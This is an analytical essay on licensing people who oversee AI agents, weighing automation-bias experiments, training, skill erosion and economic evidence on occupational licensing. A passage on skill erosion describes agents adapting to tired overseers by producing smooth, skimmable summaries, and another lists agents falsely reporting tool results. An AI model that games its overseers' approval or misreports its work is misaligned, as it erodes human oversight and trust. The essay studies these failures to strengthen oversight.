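| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the AI's suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists read the mammograms correctly more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of them wrong. The moderately experienced group scored only five points higher than the inexperienced group, so most of the benefit of experience seems to come late in a career. When the suggestions were right, all three groups scored within three points of one another, so an exam with only correct AI output would hardly distinguish experienced radiologists from beginners.

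*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions that the AI in this experiment was simulated and that the figures do not carry over directly to practice. A hospital would probably soon stop using a real system that was wrong on 12 of every 40 mammograms. Radiologists also cannot be randomly assigned to experience levels, so the differences between groups may not be due to experience alone. Weaker readers may have left the field before they could join the most experienced group.

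In the study of knee scans that Bauer cites, also from 2023, 40 clinicians each diagnosed 200 scans both with and without AI, two weeks apart. Wrong AI diagnoses turned correct answers into incorrect ones 1.6 times per person among specialists in sports medicine, 3.1 times among trainees in that specialty, and 4.5 times among other orthopedic clinicians. Those other clinicians had as many years of practice as the specialists, so knowledge of this particular injury seems to have mattered more than seniority.

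But the same AI raised the non-specialists' accuracy from 79.0% to 95.5%, while the specialists went from 96.5% to 98.2%. The non-specialists, whom the AI misled most often, also gained the most from it, and with its help they nearly matched unaided specialists. A rule that only specialists may work with the AI would have prevented a few misled diagnoses per person, but it would also have excluded people who performed almost as well. Such a rule might still be worthwhile where specialists are plentiful.

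A more recent experiment found a much stronger effect of expertise. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiologists at two stages of training on written breast-imaging cases. The odds of automation bias were about one eleventh as high in the more advanced group. The sample was small, participants read descriptions instead of images, and the paper calls for confirmation in larger groups.

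These studies are the best evidence for requiring some qualification, since people who know a subject well are harder to mislead about it. But they support years of professional training rather than a short course in oversight. The overseer at the wholesale company would need that much training in payments, file systems and tax software to be as hard to mislead across one evening's queue.

### What training in AI adds

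A more realistic license would require training in how AI systems work and fail. The trial that comes closest to testing such training is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Its participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. That is longer than the five to twelve hours in the proposal for an AI driver's licence.

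In an experiment run between June and August 2025, physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the answers. The group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and the group with some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The two groups' first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

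The average understates the effect of the errors, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, a 14-point drop overall means a drop of about 28 points on the flawed ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably even larger.

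These physicians lost 14 points despite twenty hours of training. But every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much the course helped. Untrained physicians might have lost just as many points, or many more.

KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a seminar announcement from a Saudi university, credits a course in AI literacy with improving diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points, but the figure probably doesn't measure the effect of training. It appears to come from *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of 60 physicians who had all received AI training. Akhtar, in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, registered a trial with the same kind of design, in which every doctor has at least ten hours of training and only some have access to ChatGPT. Such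 a trial measures how much the model helps trained doctors, but does not measure how many of the model's errors the training helps them catch.

The knee study gives some evidence of what warnings alone can do. Beforehand, the researchers told the clinicians how accurate the AI was, showed them examples of its right and wrong diagnoses, and stressed that they should not rely on it completely, especially when its stated confidence was low. The AI still misled them most in a range where its confidence was only 25%. The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, who all knew that the AI made mistakes but denied that it had misled them. This study, too, had no unwarned group, so it cannot show whether the warnings prevented some errors.

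None of these studies compares trained with untrained people on an AI system's errors, and no such trial seems to exist for overseers of agents, so nobody knows how long any benefit would last. The gap is surprising because the comparison would be easy to run. A company could train half of its overseers, test everyone on the same planted errors a week later, and repeat the test after six months.

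There is still good reason to expect some benefit from training, because agents make characteristic mistakes that a newcomer would not anticipate. Mitchell and colleagues list several, including calls to tools that don't exist, calls to real tools with the wrong settings, and false reports of what a tool returned. An overseer who has learned about false reports will look up the supplier's record instead of trusting the agent's statement that it checked. This knowledge is easy to teach, though it may need updating with each new version of the agent.

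Training would probably work better if it showed people their own mistakes. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the same study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. The clinicians who were sure that the AI had never misled them might have become more careful after seeing a list of the scans where it had. Overseers of agents could get a similar list by practicing on planted errors, as airport security screeners already do.

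### Whether overseeing agents erodes skill

Even if training works, the job may erode the skills people gained. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Catching an agent's errors takes knowledge of the work, awareness of what the agent is doing, and critical judgment. People keep these abilities by using them, but the overseer watches while the agent does the work that would exercise them. The better the agent, the less practice the overseer gets, and the less prepared they are when a rare, serious error occurs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

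*The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 commentary from the World Economic Forum, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. The lawyer may eventually lose the instinct for noticing a missing clause.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the agents could adapt to their weakened overseers. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for producing confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Overseers would then be even less likely to look closely.

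The evidence for this argument is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues support the claim of lasting skill loss with a study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, research on critical thinking among users of AI tools, and brain recordings of people who wrote essays with a language model. None of these people were overseeing agents. The essay writers had reduced connectivity between brain regions, but that doesn't show that they would miss more errors in someone else's work.

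Their evidence about agents comes mostly from software developers. In one study, developers took shortcuts such as assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests, and became "cognitively distant from the code they must review". Other developers have described how dull it is to supervise a coding agent. These accounts show that people disengage while they oversee agents, but a bored developer may be just as good at finding errors the next day. Showing that overseers become worse at finding errors would require testing the same people when they start and again after months on the job.

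Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users do. If overseeing agents quickly eroded people's judgment, one might expect experienced users to intervene less. This is only weak evidence against the argument, though, because an interruption may have nothing to do with an error, and people who keep using a coding agent may differ from those who give up.

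Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize actions in the middle of a plan. They also think agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. Both replies are reasonable, but only measurements over time can show whether people adapt or decline. For now, it is well supported that overseers of agents lose attention, and plausible but untested that they lose skill.

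If skill fades, a license could make the problem worse. Both Mitchell and colleagues and the World Economic Forum recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. A bookkeeper who oversees the accounts agent two evenings a week and handles payments on the other days gets that practice automatically. A license would encourage companies to make oversight a separate, full-time job, since they would want as many hours of oversight as possible from each license holder. Licensed overseers would start out knowing more about oversight but might gradually lose their bookkeeping skills.

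### When the agent knows more than its overseer

All of this assumes that a sufficiently skilled person could recognize the error, and that assumption is becoming less safe. The World Economic Forum's commentary compares scores on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which experts with PhDs score about 65%. The strongest version of GPT-4 scored 39% when researchers released the test in late 2023, and by 2026 the leading model was scoring about 94%.

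A similar result had appeared in medicine by 2024. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians who had the model presumably gained so little because they either failed to ask it the right questions or disregarded its correct answers.

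An overseer who rejects correct answers raises the false alarm rate, and the GPQA scores show how high it could go. Suppose an agent gets 940 of 1,000 questions right. An expert who would get 65% right works out each answer independently and stops the agent whenever the two disagree. If the expert is just as accurate on the questions the agent gets wrong, the expert catches at least 39 of the 60 errors but also stops 329 correct answers, roughly eight for every error caught. The expert would probably catch fewer errors in practice, because the same questions tend to be hard for both.

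Eight needless delays may be worth accepting to prevent one wrong drug dose. But more study would reduce such delays only slowly, because an overseer who improved from 65% to 75% would still stop 235 correct answers. Where agents are this far ahead of their overseers, raising the passing score on a subject exam is an inefficient way to improve oversight.

Overseers can still make checks that don't require them to know more than the agent. The wholesale company's overseer can call the supplier on a number from an old invoice and ask about the new bank details. Before approving the deletion of 2,300 files, the overseer can confirm that a backup exists. Such checks would catch expensive errors however capable the agent is, and a beginner can learn them in an afternoon. But they depend on knowing where the company keeps its old invoices and who can restore its backups, which a national licensing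 exam could not cover.

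## Whether licensing an occupation improves the work

Evidence on the effects of licensing has to come from occupations that already require a license. Economists have compared the work of drivers, home-improvement workers, teachers and accountants under stricter and looser rules. Most modern studies find no consistent improvement under stricter rules. The clearest exception is midwifery in the early twentieth century, when fewer women died in childbirth after American states began to license midwives.

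### What a fair comparison requires

Suppose a company found that its licensed overseers missed 5% of agents' errors and its unlicensed ones missed 10%. Licensing may have caused the difference, but it may also have arisen because the company gave the licensed overseers easier cases, or because the people who chose to get a license were already more careful.

Differences between the cases two groups handle can reverse a comparison of their results. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen 2022, a working paper revised in December 2025) compared nurse practitioners with physicians in the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Among comparable patients, those treated by nurse practitioners had longer visits, cost more to treat, and had more preventable hospital stays in the following month. The unadjusted averages favored nurse practitioners on all three measures,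 with visits of 120 minutes against 175 for physicians, because the departments gave nurse practitioners healthier patients.

Differences between workers are harder to remove. Even if customers are assigned to workers at random, licensed workers may do better because better workers get licenses. An employer can prefer a licensed candidate without knowing why licensed workers do better, but a government considering a requirement needs to know the reason, because making everyone take a course does not give them the other qualities of people who would have taken it voluntarily.

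The usual solution is to compare how results change in places that introduce a license and in similar places that keep their old rules. If errors fall from 20 to 15 per 1,000 in a state that introduces a license, and from 20 to 17 in similar states that don't, the license probably prevented two errors per 1,000. This method also captures effects that a comparison of individual workers misses, such as harm to customers who settle for a worse alternative because licensed workers have become scarce.

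### Uber drivers in New Jersey and Houston

Uber's dispatch system assigns passengers to drivers almost at random, because it chooses drivers by how near they are and ignores whether they are licensed. *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compare licensed and unlicensed drivers in two places.

New York City licenses Uber drivers, who must take a defensive driving course, a class on wheelchair-accessible vehicles and a 24-hour course on driving for hire, and pass a fingerprint check. The process costs at least $2,000. New Jersey requires no such license but lets New York drivers pick up passengers there, so licensed and unlicensed drivers serve the same area. Houston required a license and a fingerprint check until May 2017, when a Texas law overrode the city's rules and unlicensed drivers began working alongside licensed ones.

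Hall and colleagues measured quality with passengers' star ratings and sensor data on driving. They found no consistent evidence that licensing improved either. In Houston, drivers who started after deregulation were indistinguishable in quality from those who had held licenses, although the two groups differed markedly in age and experience.

Hicks's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *Essays on historical and contemporary occupational licensing in the United States*, is an earlier version of the work and gives more detail. The U.S. Department of Labor reviewed it in May 2026. Hicks compared trips where the nearest driver was licensed and the next nearest was unlicensed with trips where the order was reversed.

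| | New Jersey | Houston |
|---|---|---|
| Trips by licensed drivers | 481,474 | 83,415 |
| Trips by unlicensed drivers | 983,114 | 80,733 |
| Licensed drivers' star ratings | Lower | Higher |
| Licensed drivers' hard braking | Less | More |

The two places had opposite results. One possible explanation is that New York's defensive driving course reduced hard braking, while Houston's license, which mainly involved a background check, did not improve driving. But the drivers may also differ in ways other than licensing, because random dispatch only makes their passengers similar. The U.S. Department of Labor rated the causal evidence as low for both places. In New Jersey, Hicks adjusted only for drivers' age and sex, and in Houston the groups' experience differed too much for any adjustment to work.

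The study has two other limitations as evidence about licensing. Drivers in both groups presumably all had ordinary driver's licenses, so the researchers were testing an additional requirement on people who had already passed a driving test. Uber supplied the data, and one of the researchers worked there when the team wrote an earlier draft, which also found little effect on satisfaction or safety.

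Uber also monitors how its unlicensed drivers drive and can remove them for poor ratings. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance* describes a comparison in Chicago between these drivers and taxi drivers, who go through a rigorous licensing process but face no such consequences on the app. The Uber drivers did better on speeding and sudden braking, while the taxi drivers used their phones less and took quicker routes. Monitoring may therefore provide some of the benefits of licensing, which matters for overseers because deployers can monitor them too.

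### What customers notice

A license might also help by showing customers whom to trust. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues tested this in *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2024), using transactions from a large online platform for home-improvement services. The platform verified workers' licenses and displayed customers' reviews. The reviews affected customers' choices more than the licenses did, and a survey of consumers outside the platform supported this conclusion.

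Farronato and colleagues then compared states with stricter and looser requirements. The stricter states had less competition and higher prices, but demand and customer satisfaction were no higher. If customers had valued the extra training, at least one of the two should have been higher.

A deployer with its own record of an overseer's performance is in a similar position to these customers. Knowing how many of 200 planted errors the overseer caught would be more useful to it than a certificate, just as 200 reviews are more useful to a customer than a license number.

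The broadest recent study, *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine, 2026), matched licensing requirements to consumer ratings across 38 occupations and 15 million American establishments. It found that licensing was generally not associated with higher ratings and was sometimes associated with lower ones.

The study's size makes a large, general effect of licensing on ratings unlikely, but the licensed and unlicensed groups may still differ in other ways that affect ratings. Governments may license an occupation because its customers were having trouble, so low ratings could be a cause of licensing rather than a result. Customers who pay more may also expect more, and give a competent but expensive worker four stars. The Institute for Humane Studies, a free-market organization at George Mason University, funded the research, though that alone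 is no reason to reject the result.

### Teachers and accountants

Student test scores measure teachers' work more directly than ratings do. *What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness?* (Kane, Rockoff and Staiger, 2008) used six years of data on students and recently hired teachers in New York City's public schools. Teachers' initial certification status made only a small difference to their students' scores. But some teachers were consistently much more effective than others with the same certification and experience.

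Kane and colleagues concluded that a teacher's results in the first two years predicted later effectiveness better than certification did. According to the Hoover Institution, they advised school districts to give less weight to credentials and more to early performance, in order to keep effective teachers and dismiss ineffective ones.

This advice would be easier to follow for overseers of agents than for teachers. A school has to wait for exams and separate a teacher's contribution from that of families and earlier teachers. A deployer could plant 20 errors a month among an overseer's cases and record whether the overseer caught each one, which would give it 60 results after three months and 480 after two years. It could also measure how often the overseer wrongly flagged correct actions in the same queue.

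Schools had selected all of the teachers in the New York study, with or without certification, so the result does not show that anyone could teach. An employer that selects badly might benefit more from an outside standard. Other research on teachers is less clear. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing, lists eight studies of teachers in *Appendix C* to one of its reports and classifies five of them as mixed. One of the five is Larsen's *Occupational licensing and quality* (2015), which used student test scores to examine how the effects of licensing vary. The institute classifies a 2008 study of New York teachers by Boyd and colleagues, including Rockoff, as positive.

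Accountancy provides a test of adding education to an existing license. Under the 150-hour rule, new certified public accountants need 150 credit hours of college, about a year more than the 120 in a typical bachelor's degree. Barrios (2022) measured quality by how long accountants took to earn promotion and how long they stayed at a firm. The Institute for Justice codes the result as no effect, and does the same for a 2020 study of the rule that looked at licensing exam scores.

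Promotion is an imperfect measure, since people are also promoted for bringing in clients. But it reflects the opinion of employers who have watched someone work for years, and most overseers will also have employers who can judge them this way. If an extra year of college made no difference that accounting firms noticed, a few more months of general study might do little for an overseer who already knows the job. Neither study tests what would happen if accountants needed no qualification at all.

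### Midwives and deaths in childbirth

The history of midwifery provides such a test. In the early twentieth century, American women usually gave birth at home with a doctor or a midwife, and about 700 died for every 100,000 live births. Many midwives had no formal training, and most states did not regulate them. About half of maternal deaths at the turn of the century were from puerperal fever, an infection that attendants could spread with unwashed hands.

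Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, studied how maternal mortality changed when states began to require a license. They collected deaths by state and year from 1900 to 1940. During that period 22 states had a license requirement, and for 18 of them the data covered years both before and after it was introduced. They estimated the change in mortality after accounting for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country in a given year.

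Licensing midwives reduced maternal mortality by 7% to 8%. Because midwives attended only about 40% of births before the First World War, the effect on their own patients must have been larger. If all of a 7.3% reduction came from those births, and they were about as dangerous as other births, deaths among midwives' patients fell by 7.3/40, or about 18%.

Better hygiene or other public health measures could have produced the same pattern if states adopted them at the same time as licensing. Anderson and colleagues therefore checked deaths that midwives could not have affected. Licensing had no detectable effect on deaths from tetanus or from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth, both of which would have fallen if cleanliness had improved generally. Before the laws took effect, maternal mortality was not falling faster in the licensing states.

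The reduction was about 9% in cities and about 3.5% in rural areas, though chance could explain the rural figure. By many accounts, cities enforced the laws more strictly. In a separate analysis of 539 towns and cities, which included local licensing rules, the estimated reduction was about 7% once each place was allowed its own trend.

The states' requirements varied widely. Eight of the 18 asked only for basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor when a birth became difficult. Five states required an exam, and another five generally required graduation from a school of midwifery.

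Requiring midwives to have basic instruction reduced maternal mortality by about 5%, as did requiring an exam. Requiring midwifery school was associated with a reduction of about 13%, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the three requirements differed in effect. Most of the evidence for licensing midwives therefore does not depend on a demanding test. A South Carolina official described the instruction there as "what not to do, and the simple rules for ordinary cleanliness".

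Such simple rules could save lives because they addressed a common cause of death that midwives could control. Deaths from puerperal fever fell by about 8%. Deaths from other causes fell by about 7%, perhaps because licensed midwives had learned to recognize complications and call a doctor in time.

Doctors campaigned for the laws by blaming midwives for puerperal fever, although studies at the time found higher death rates among doctors' patients than among those of trained midwives. Many midwives were Black or foreign-born and had little political power to resist. The laws fit Friedman and Stigler's picture of a profession restricting its competitors, but they still prevented deaths. Evidence that a license serves someone's interests therefore doesn't show that it fails to protect the public.

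### Changes to rules that already exist

Later studies in health care mostly find smaller effects or none. Anderson and colleagues summarize several of these studies. Air Force recruits who grew up in states with the strictest licensing of dentists had no healthier teeth than recruits from other states. Requiring physicians to supervise certified nurse-midwives had no detectable effect on birth weight or birth injuries, and barring nurse practitioners from prescribing controlled drugs had no detectable effect on infant deaths.

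These studies examined stricter rules for people who were already trained and licensed. The midwifery laws introduced a requirement where there had been none. That could explain why they achieved more, since learning a basic practice such as handwashing may improve the work more than an extra course does for someone already trained.

Kiser used births from 1989 to 2021 to study what happened when states began to license midwives who were not nurses. Home births rose by 20% to 30%, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. The study helps to show why the starting point matters, because these licenses gave families more choice of midwife, whereas the early laws restricted who could do the work. The women who responded most included college graduates and those with low-risk pregnancies, who may have had less to gain from a minimum standard.

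One study found that state regulations raised the quality of child care centers but reduced their number. Whether children benefited overall depends partly on where the families who lost a place went instead.

### How much skill overlaps between credentials

A credential can reflect a real average difference in skill and still be a poor guide to individuals. Chan and Chen measured both the average difference and how well the credential predicts individual skill in veterans' emergency departments, where nurse practitioners were allowed to work without a physician's supervision from December 2016. Physicians train for about twice as many years as nurse practitioners and are paid about twice as much. Both groups are licensed, so the study compares two levels of training and does not isolate the effect of a license.

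Chan and Chen used data on 1.1 million visits to 44 departments between January 2017 and January 2020. Some days had more nurse practitioners on duty than otherwise similar days, and patients who arrived on those days were more likely to see one, for reasons unrelated to how ill they were. The researchers compared patients across these days to estimate the effect of seeing a nurse practitioner instead of a physician.

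On average, nurse practitioners kept patients 11% longer and spent 7% more on their emergency care. Their patients had 20% more preventable hospital stays in the next 30 days, but no statistically detectable difference in deaths. The gaps in visit length and cost were smaller for patients with fewer illnesses and less severe conditions, and some differences were smaller among staff who had seen more patients.

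So physicians' additional training and selection seem to matter. But when Chan and Chen compared random pairs of one nurse practitioner and one physician, the nurse practitioner was more productive in as many as 38% of pairs. The figure would be 50% if the credential didn't predict productivity, and zero if every physician were more productive than every nurse practitioner.

Productivity differed more within each profession than it did, on average, between nurse practitioners and physicians. A provider a quarter of the way up the range of productivity generated about $900,000 more in medical spending a year than one three quarters of the way up, which is about three times the average gap between the two professions. Yet providers' pay and the difficulty of their cases had little relation to their productivity, perhaps because their employer couldn't easily see it.

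Nurse practitioners ordered more scans and consulted specialists more often than physicians did. They were also more likely to prescribe antibiotics, which can be dangerous to withhold by mistake, and less likely to prescribe opioids, which can be dangerous to give by mistake. Chan and Chen consider this pattern consistent with people adjusting to having less skill. An overseer with less skill might similarly stop more payments to be safe.

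If skill among overseers varies in the same way, requiring a demanding credential for every approval would exclude many people who are better than some of those it admits. The findings better support reserving difficult cases for people with more training. The wholesale company could let any competent employee approve deleting duplicate files, but have a programmer review changes to the code that calculates sales tax. It would still need to measure each person's results, because people differ widely in skill even after long professional training.

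### Counting the earlier studies

The Institute for Justice lists 29 studies of licensing and quality. It coded 12 as finding no effect, nine as mixed, five as positive and three as negative. The table groups the studies by what the researchers measured.

| Measure of quality | Positive | No effect | Mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, complaints, satisfaction or disciplinary actions | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
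| Students' test scores and graduation rates | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Deaths, dental health or malpractice | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Other measures | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 9 | 3 |

Only about one study in six found a clear benefit, and the count would strongly support licensing only if the institute had miscoded many studies. But the count is crude. It gives a study in which judges scored florists' arrangements the same weight as the study of maternal deaths. The institute itself published the florist study and another of tour guides, and it classified both as "no effect". It also classified the New York teacher study that way, although Kane and colleagues found a small effect.

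A finding of "no effect" can also mean that the study was too small, or its measure too rough, to detect one. Many of the studies, like those of the accountants' 150-hour rule, compare stricter requirements with looser ones, so they provide little evidence on whether some minimum requirement is better than none.

The Institute for Justice compared Yelp ratings on either side of state borders for six occupations, including locksmiths, barbers and tree trimmers. Seven of nine comparisons showed no significant difference, and in the other two, ratings were higher where the rules were less burdensome. The institute concluded that policymakers should reject or repeal licenses that are not necessary to protect the public. In a separate paper, *Across Occupations, Research Finds Licensing Benefits Few but Costs Many*, it acknowledges that there is less research on licensing's effects on quality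 and safety than on its economic effects.

Janna Johnson's *Occupational Licensing in the United States*, a review in the Winter 2026 issue of the Journal of Economic Perspectives, is a more neutral check, and Conversable Economist recommends it as a starting point. Miron (2026), in *Freeing Workers to Work*, argues that existing evidence does not support the claim that licensing keeps out low-quality providers, and links to an article in that journal, apparently Johnson's. This agrees with the tally, but Miron writes for the Cato Institute, which favors deregulation. A lack of evidence for a benefit is also weaker than evidence that there is none.

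### Why ratings can miss the worst harm

The harm that matters most for overseers is rare and serious, such as a deleted customer database or a leak of private records. Ratings and complaints are poor measures of it. A homeowner can see whether a painter was punctual and left the floor clean, but not whether an electrician's wiring will start a fire in six years, so the electrician may have five-star ratings from every customer until then.

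Even a very large study can include too few disasters to show whether licensing prevents them. If unlicensed Uber drivers had a serious crash on one trip in 100,000 and a license halved that risk, the unlicensed drivers in Hicks's New Jersey data would have had about ten such crashes. The licensed drivers would have had two or three, instead of the five or so they would have had without the license's effect. That difference could easily be luck, so the study could have reported no effect even though the license halved the risk.

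Researchers often respond by measuring something more common. Hard braking is a reasonable choice because it is plausibly related to crashes. Other substitutes are less convincing. A study on the Institute for Justice's list used flight delays to evaluate a law meant to make airline pilots safer. Punctuality matters to passengers, but a delay can also result from a pilot's safe decision not to take off in dangerous weather.

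The number of complaints could rise after a state introduces a license even if the work improves, because a licensing board gives customers somewhere to complain. It could also stay low because the people harmed don't know who caused the harm. Someone whose data an AI agent exposed would probably never learn which overseer approved the action, so they couldn't rate that overseer. Since harm to outsiders is the main reason to consider licensing overseers, a study based on deployers' satisfaction would leave out much of the possible benefit.

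Insurance premiums may be a better measure. An insurer pays for rare losses across thousands of clients and has a financial reason to notice which groups cause them. Two of the 29 studies used premiums. A 1986 study of accountants found no effect of licensing, and a 1978 study of dentists, which also looked at dental health, had mixed results. Both are old, but the same approach could work for AI agents if insurers begin to cover the agents' errors and charge deployers according to who oversees the agents.

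Ratings are a weak measure, so they leave it uncertain whether licensing prevents disasters. Studies that measured serious harm directly are not much more favorable to licensing. Of the six that looked at deaths, dental health or malpractice, only the midwifery study was positive. A study of mortgage brokers that measured foreclosures, a serious loss for the borrower, was one of the three negative results.

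### Whether oversight resembles midwifery

The midwifery laws worked where many people were doing dangerous work without basic training. Some agent overseers are in a similar position. For an employee who knows nothing about how agents fail, the first hour of instruction may prevent more errors than the next fifty. But many overseers already know the work they are checking. A licensing requirement would probably help most at companies that assign whoever is available without training them, and least at companies that already test their overseers.

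Midwives could also learn simple practices that prevented a common cause of death. Overseers have some equivalents, such as calling a supplier on a known number or confirming that a backup exists, but nobody has yet measured which prevent the most harm. Washing one's hands before a delivery is as useful now as it was in 1910, while advice on how a particular agent fails may be out of date within months. A short requirement built around checks that work for any agent would therefore resemble the midwifery laws more than a long exam on how current models behave would.

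The comparison between midwives and overseers is weakest on control over the outcome. A midwife was usually the only attendant at a birth, and she could wash her hands, avoid using forceps and send for a doctor. An overseer depends on the deployer for time, information and authority. If nobody more expert is on duty in the evening, the overseer also has no one to call for help.

Licensing could be easier to enforce for overseers than it was for midwives, because a system can record who approved each action. But a wrongly approved payment or a subtly incorrect tax calculation may stay hidden for years, whereas a maternal death was hard to miss.

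Licensing can also push people toward worse alternatives. If licensed midwives had become too scarce or expensive, some women would have turned to untrained neighbors, and the laws could have caused deaths. The fall in deaths suggests that any such harm was smaller than the benefit. A deployer that could not find a licensed overseer might let its agent run without one, unless the law also required human approval. The net effect on safety would then depend on how many people licensing kept out of the job.

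## What licensing costs in entrants, prices and self-interested boards

Estimates of the share of people a license keeps out of an occupation range from almost a third to none. Researchers agree more closely about pay, and most find that licensing raises it.

### Comparing the same occupation across states

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, estimated how licensing affects wages and employment by using differences in which occupations states license. For example, Texas licenses opticians and Louisiana does not. They took survey data on about 625,000 American workers from 2015 to 2018 and calculated the share in each state and occupation who said they held a government license.

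Texas might have fewer opticians than Louisiana for reasons other than licensing, so Kleiner and Soltas compared each occupation both with the same occupation in other states and with other occupations in the same state. If Texas had 20% fewer opticians per worker than Louisiana, but also 5% fewer people in occupations that neither state licenses, the license could explain only about 15 points of the gap.

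One study found that licensing everyone in a previously unlicensed occupation raised hourly wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but reduced employment by 29%. It also delayed people's entry into the occupation by about 1.1 years. A delay that long would be a problem for overseers, since a deployer might replace an agent before the people training to oversee it had started work.

The wage estimate is much firmer than the employment estimate. In five alternative versions of the analysis, the wage increase stayed between 12% and 17%, while the fall in employment ranged from 8% to 32%. The 8% figure came from comparing similar occupations within a state and could be due to chance. Part of the 29% fall in employment may therefore reflect some states having fewer people in a whole line of work, regardless of licensing. Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge they do not fully understand why some states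 license an occupation and others don't.

Licensing most deterred workers who were likely to change occupation. Kleiner and Soltas divided workers into four groups by how often people like them changed occupation. Employment fell by 51% in the most mobile group and hardly changed in the two least mobile groups, probably because people who expect to move on have less time to earn back the cost of training. A bookkeeper who oversees the wholesale company's accounts agent two evenings a week would also have less time to earn it back. A license might drive out these part-time overseers, whose other work keeps their skills fresh. Immigrants may also find licenses harder to get. *Occupational licensing as a barrier to entry for immigrants* (Boesch, Lim and Nunn, 2023) found that licensing reduced foreign-born employment in an occupation by nearly 20%.

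Licensing also raises prices, by 3% to 13% according to the economist Edward Timmons, quoted in Econlib's *Timmons on Occupational Licensing*. Kleiner and Soltas used changes in total spending to infer how much more customers valued licensed work, and found that the extra value offset about 80% of the price increase. Higher wages made up for only about 60% of the cost of workers' training. Overall, licensing destroyed about 12% of the value that an occupation's services create, and workers bore 70% of that loss.

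These figures apply to occupations that some states license and others do not. Kleiner and Soltas left out occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine and law, and their results suggest that licensing may be beneficial there. They also assumed that bad work harms only the customer, so their estimate excludes harm to other people, which is the main reason for licensing overseers.

### Wages across borders

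In *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, Hartley and Kleiner (2026) combined existing data with new surveys in countries such as India, Mexico and South Africa. Across 44 countries, the share of workers with a required license ranged from 14% in Denmark to 42.5% in India. Licensed workers earned 6% to 19% more than comparable unlicensed workers. Some of that premium may reflect abilities that surveys do not record, since more capable people may be more likely to get a license.

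Comparing workers on either side of American state borders reduces some of these problems, because they face similar local conditions. Dodini, the researcher quoted in Reason's *Study Finds Occupational Licensing Laws Depress Wages in Other Industries*, found a premium of about 8%. Dodini also found that earnings were 1.6% to 2.3% lower where the licensed share of workers with similar skills was 10 percentage points higher. People who cannot enter licensed jobs presumably compete for other jobs and push down pay there.

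### A study that found no restriction

The sociologist Redbird (2017) came to a very different conclusion in *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages*. Redbird searched state statutes for licensing laws and studied more than 4.5 million workers in 500 occupations over 30 years. After a law passed, typical weekly wages fell by only 0.19% to 1.23%, and the number of workers rose by more than 7%. The proportions of women and Black workers also rose slightly.

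Redbird's explanation is that unlicensed occupations have barriers too, because employers hire people they know or people who seem to fit. Licensing replaces some of this informal selection with a published list of steps, and schools open to help people complete them. An applicant without connections can then point to a credential. A Cato Institute brief gives this idea some support, finding that licensing reduced the supply of workers overall, but by much less among Black workers than among white workers.

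The economists Deyo, Kleiner and Timmons (2018) challenged the result in *A Response to “New Closed Shop”*. They objected that Redbird recorded whether a law covered an occupation, not whether each worker held a license. Every state licenses engineers, for example, but most engineers can work without a license. They also pointed out that Redbird had an average of fewer than ten workers per occupation in each state and year, left out the self-employed, and estimated the employment effect without any occupations that had never required a license. Kleiner is not a neutral critic, because he helped produce many of the estimates that Redbird's study contradicts.

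The objection about coverage is a good reason to doubt the wage result, because counting unlicensed engineers as licensed would hide much of any wage premium. But that miscounting would only shrink a fall in employment toward zero, not turn it into a 7% rise. Small samples make an estimate less precise, but they don't necessarily push it upward. The missing occupations matter less if states that had not yet passed a law provided a fair comparison.

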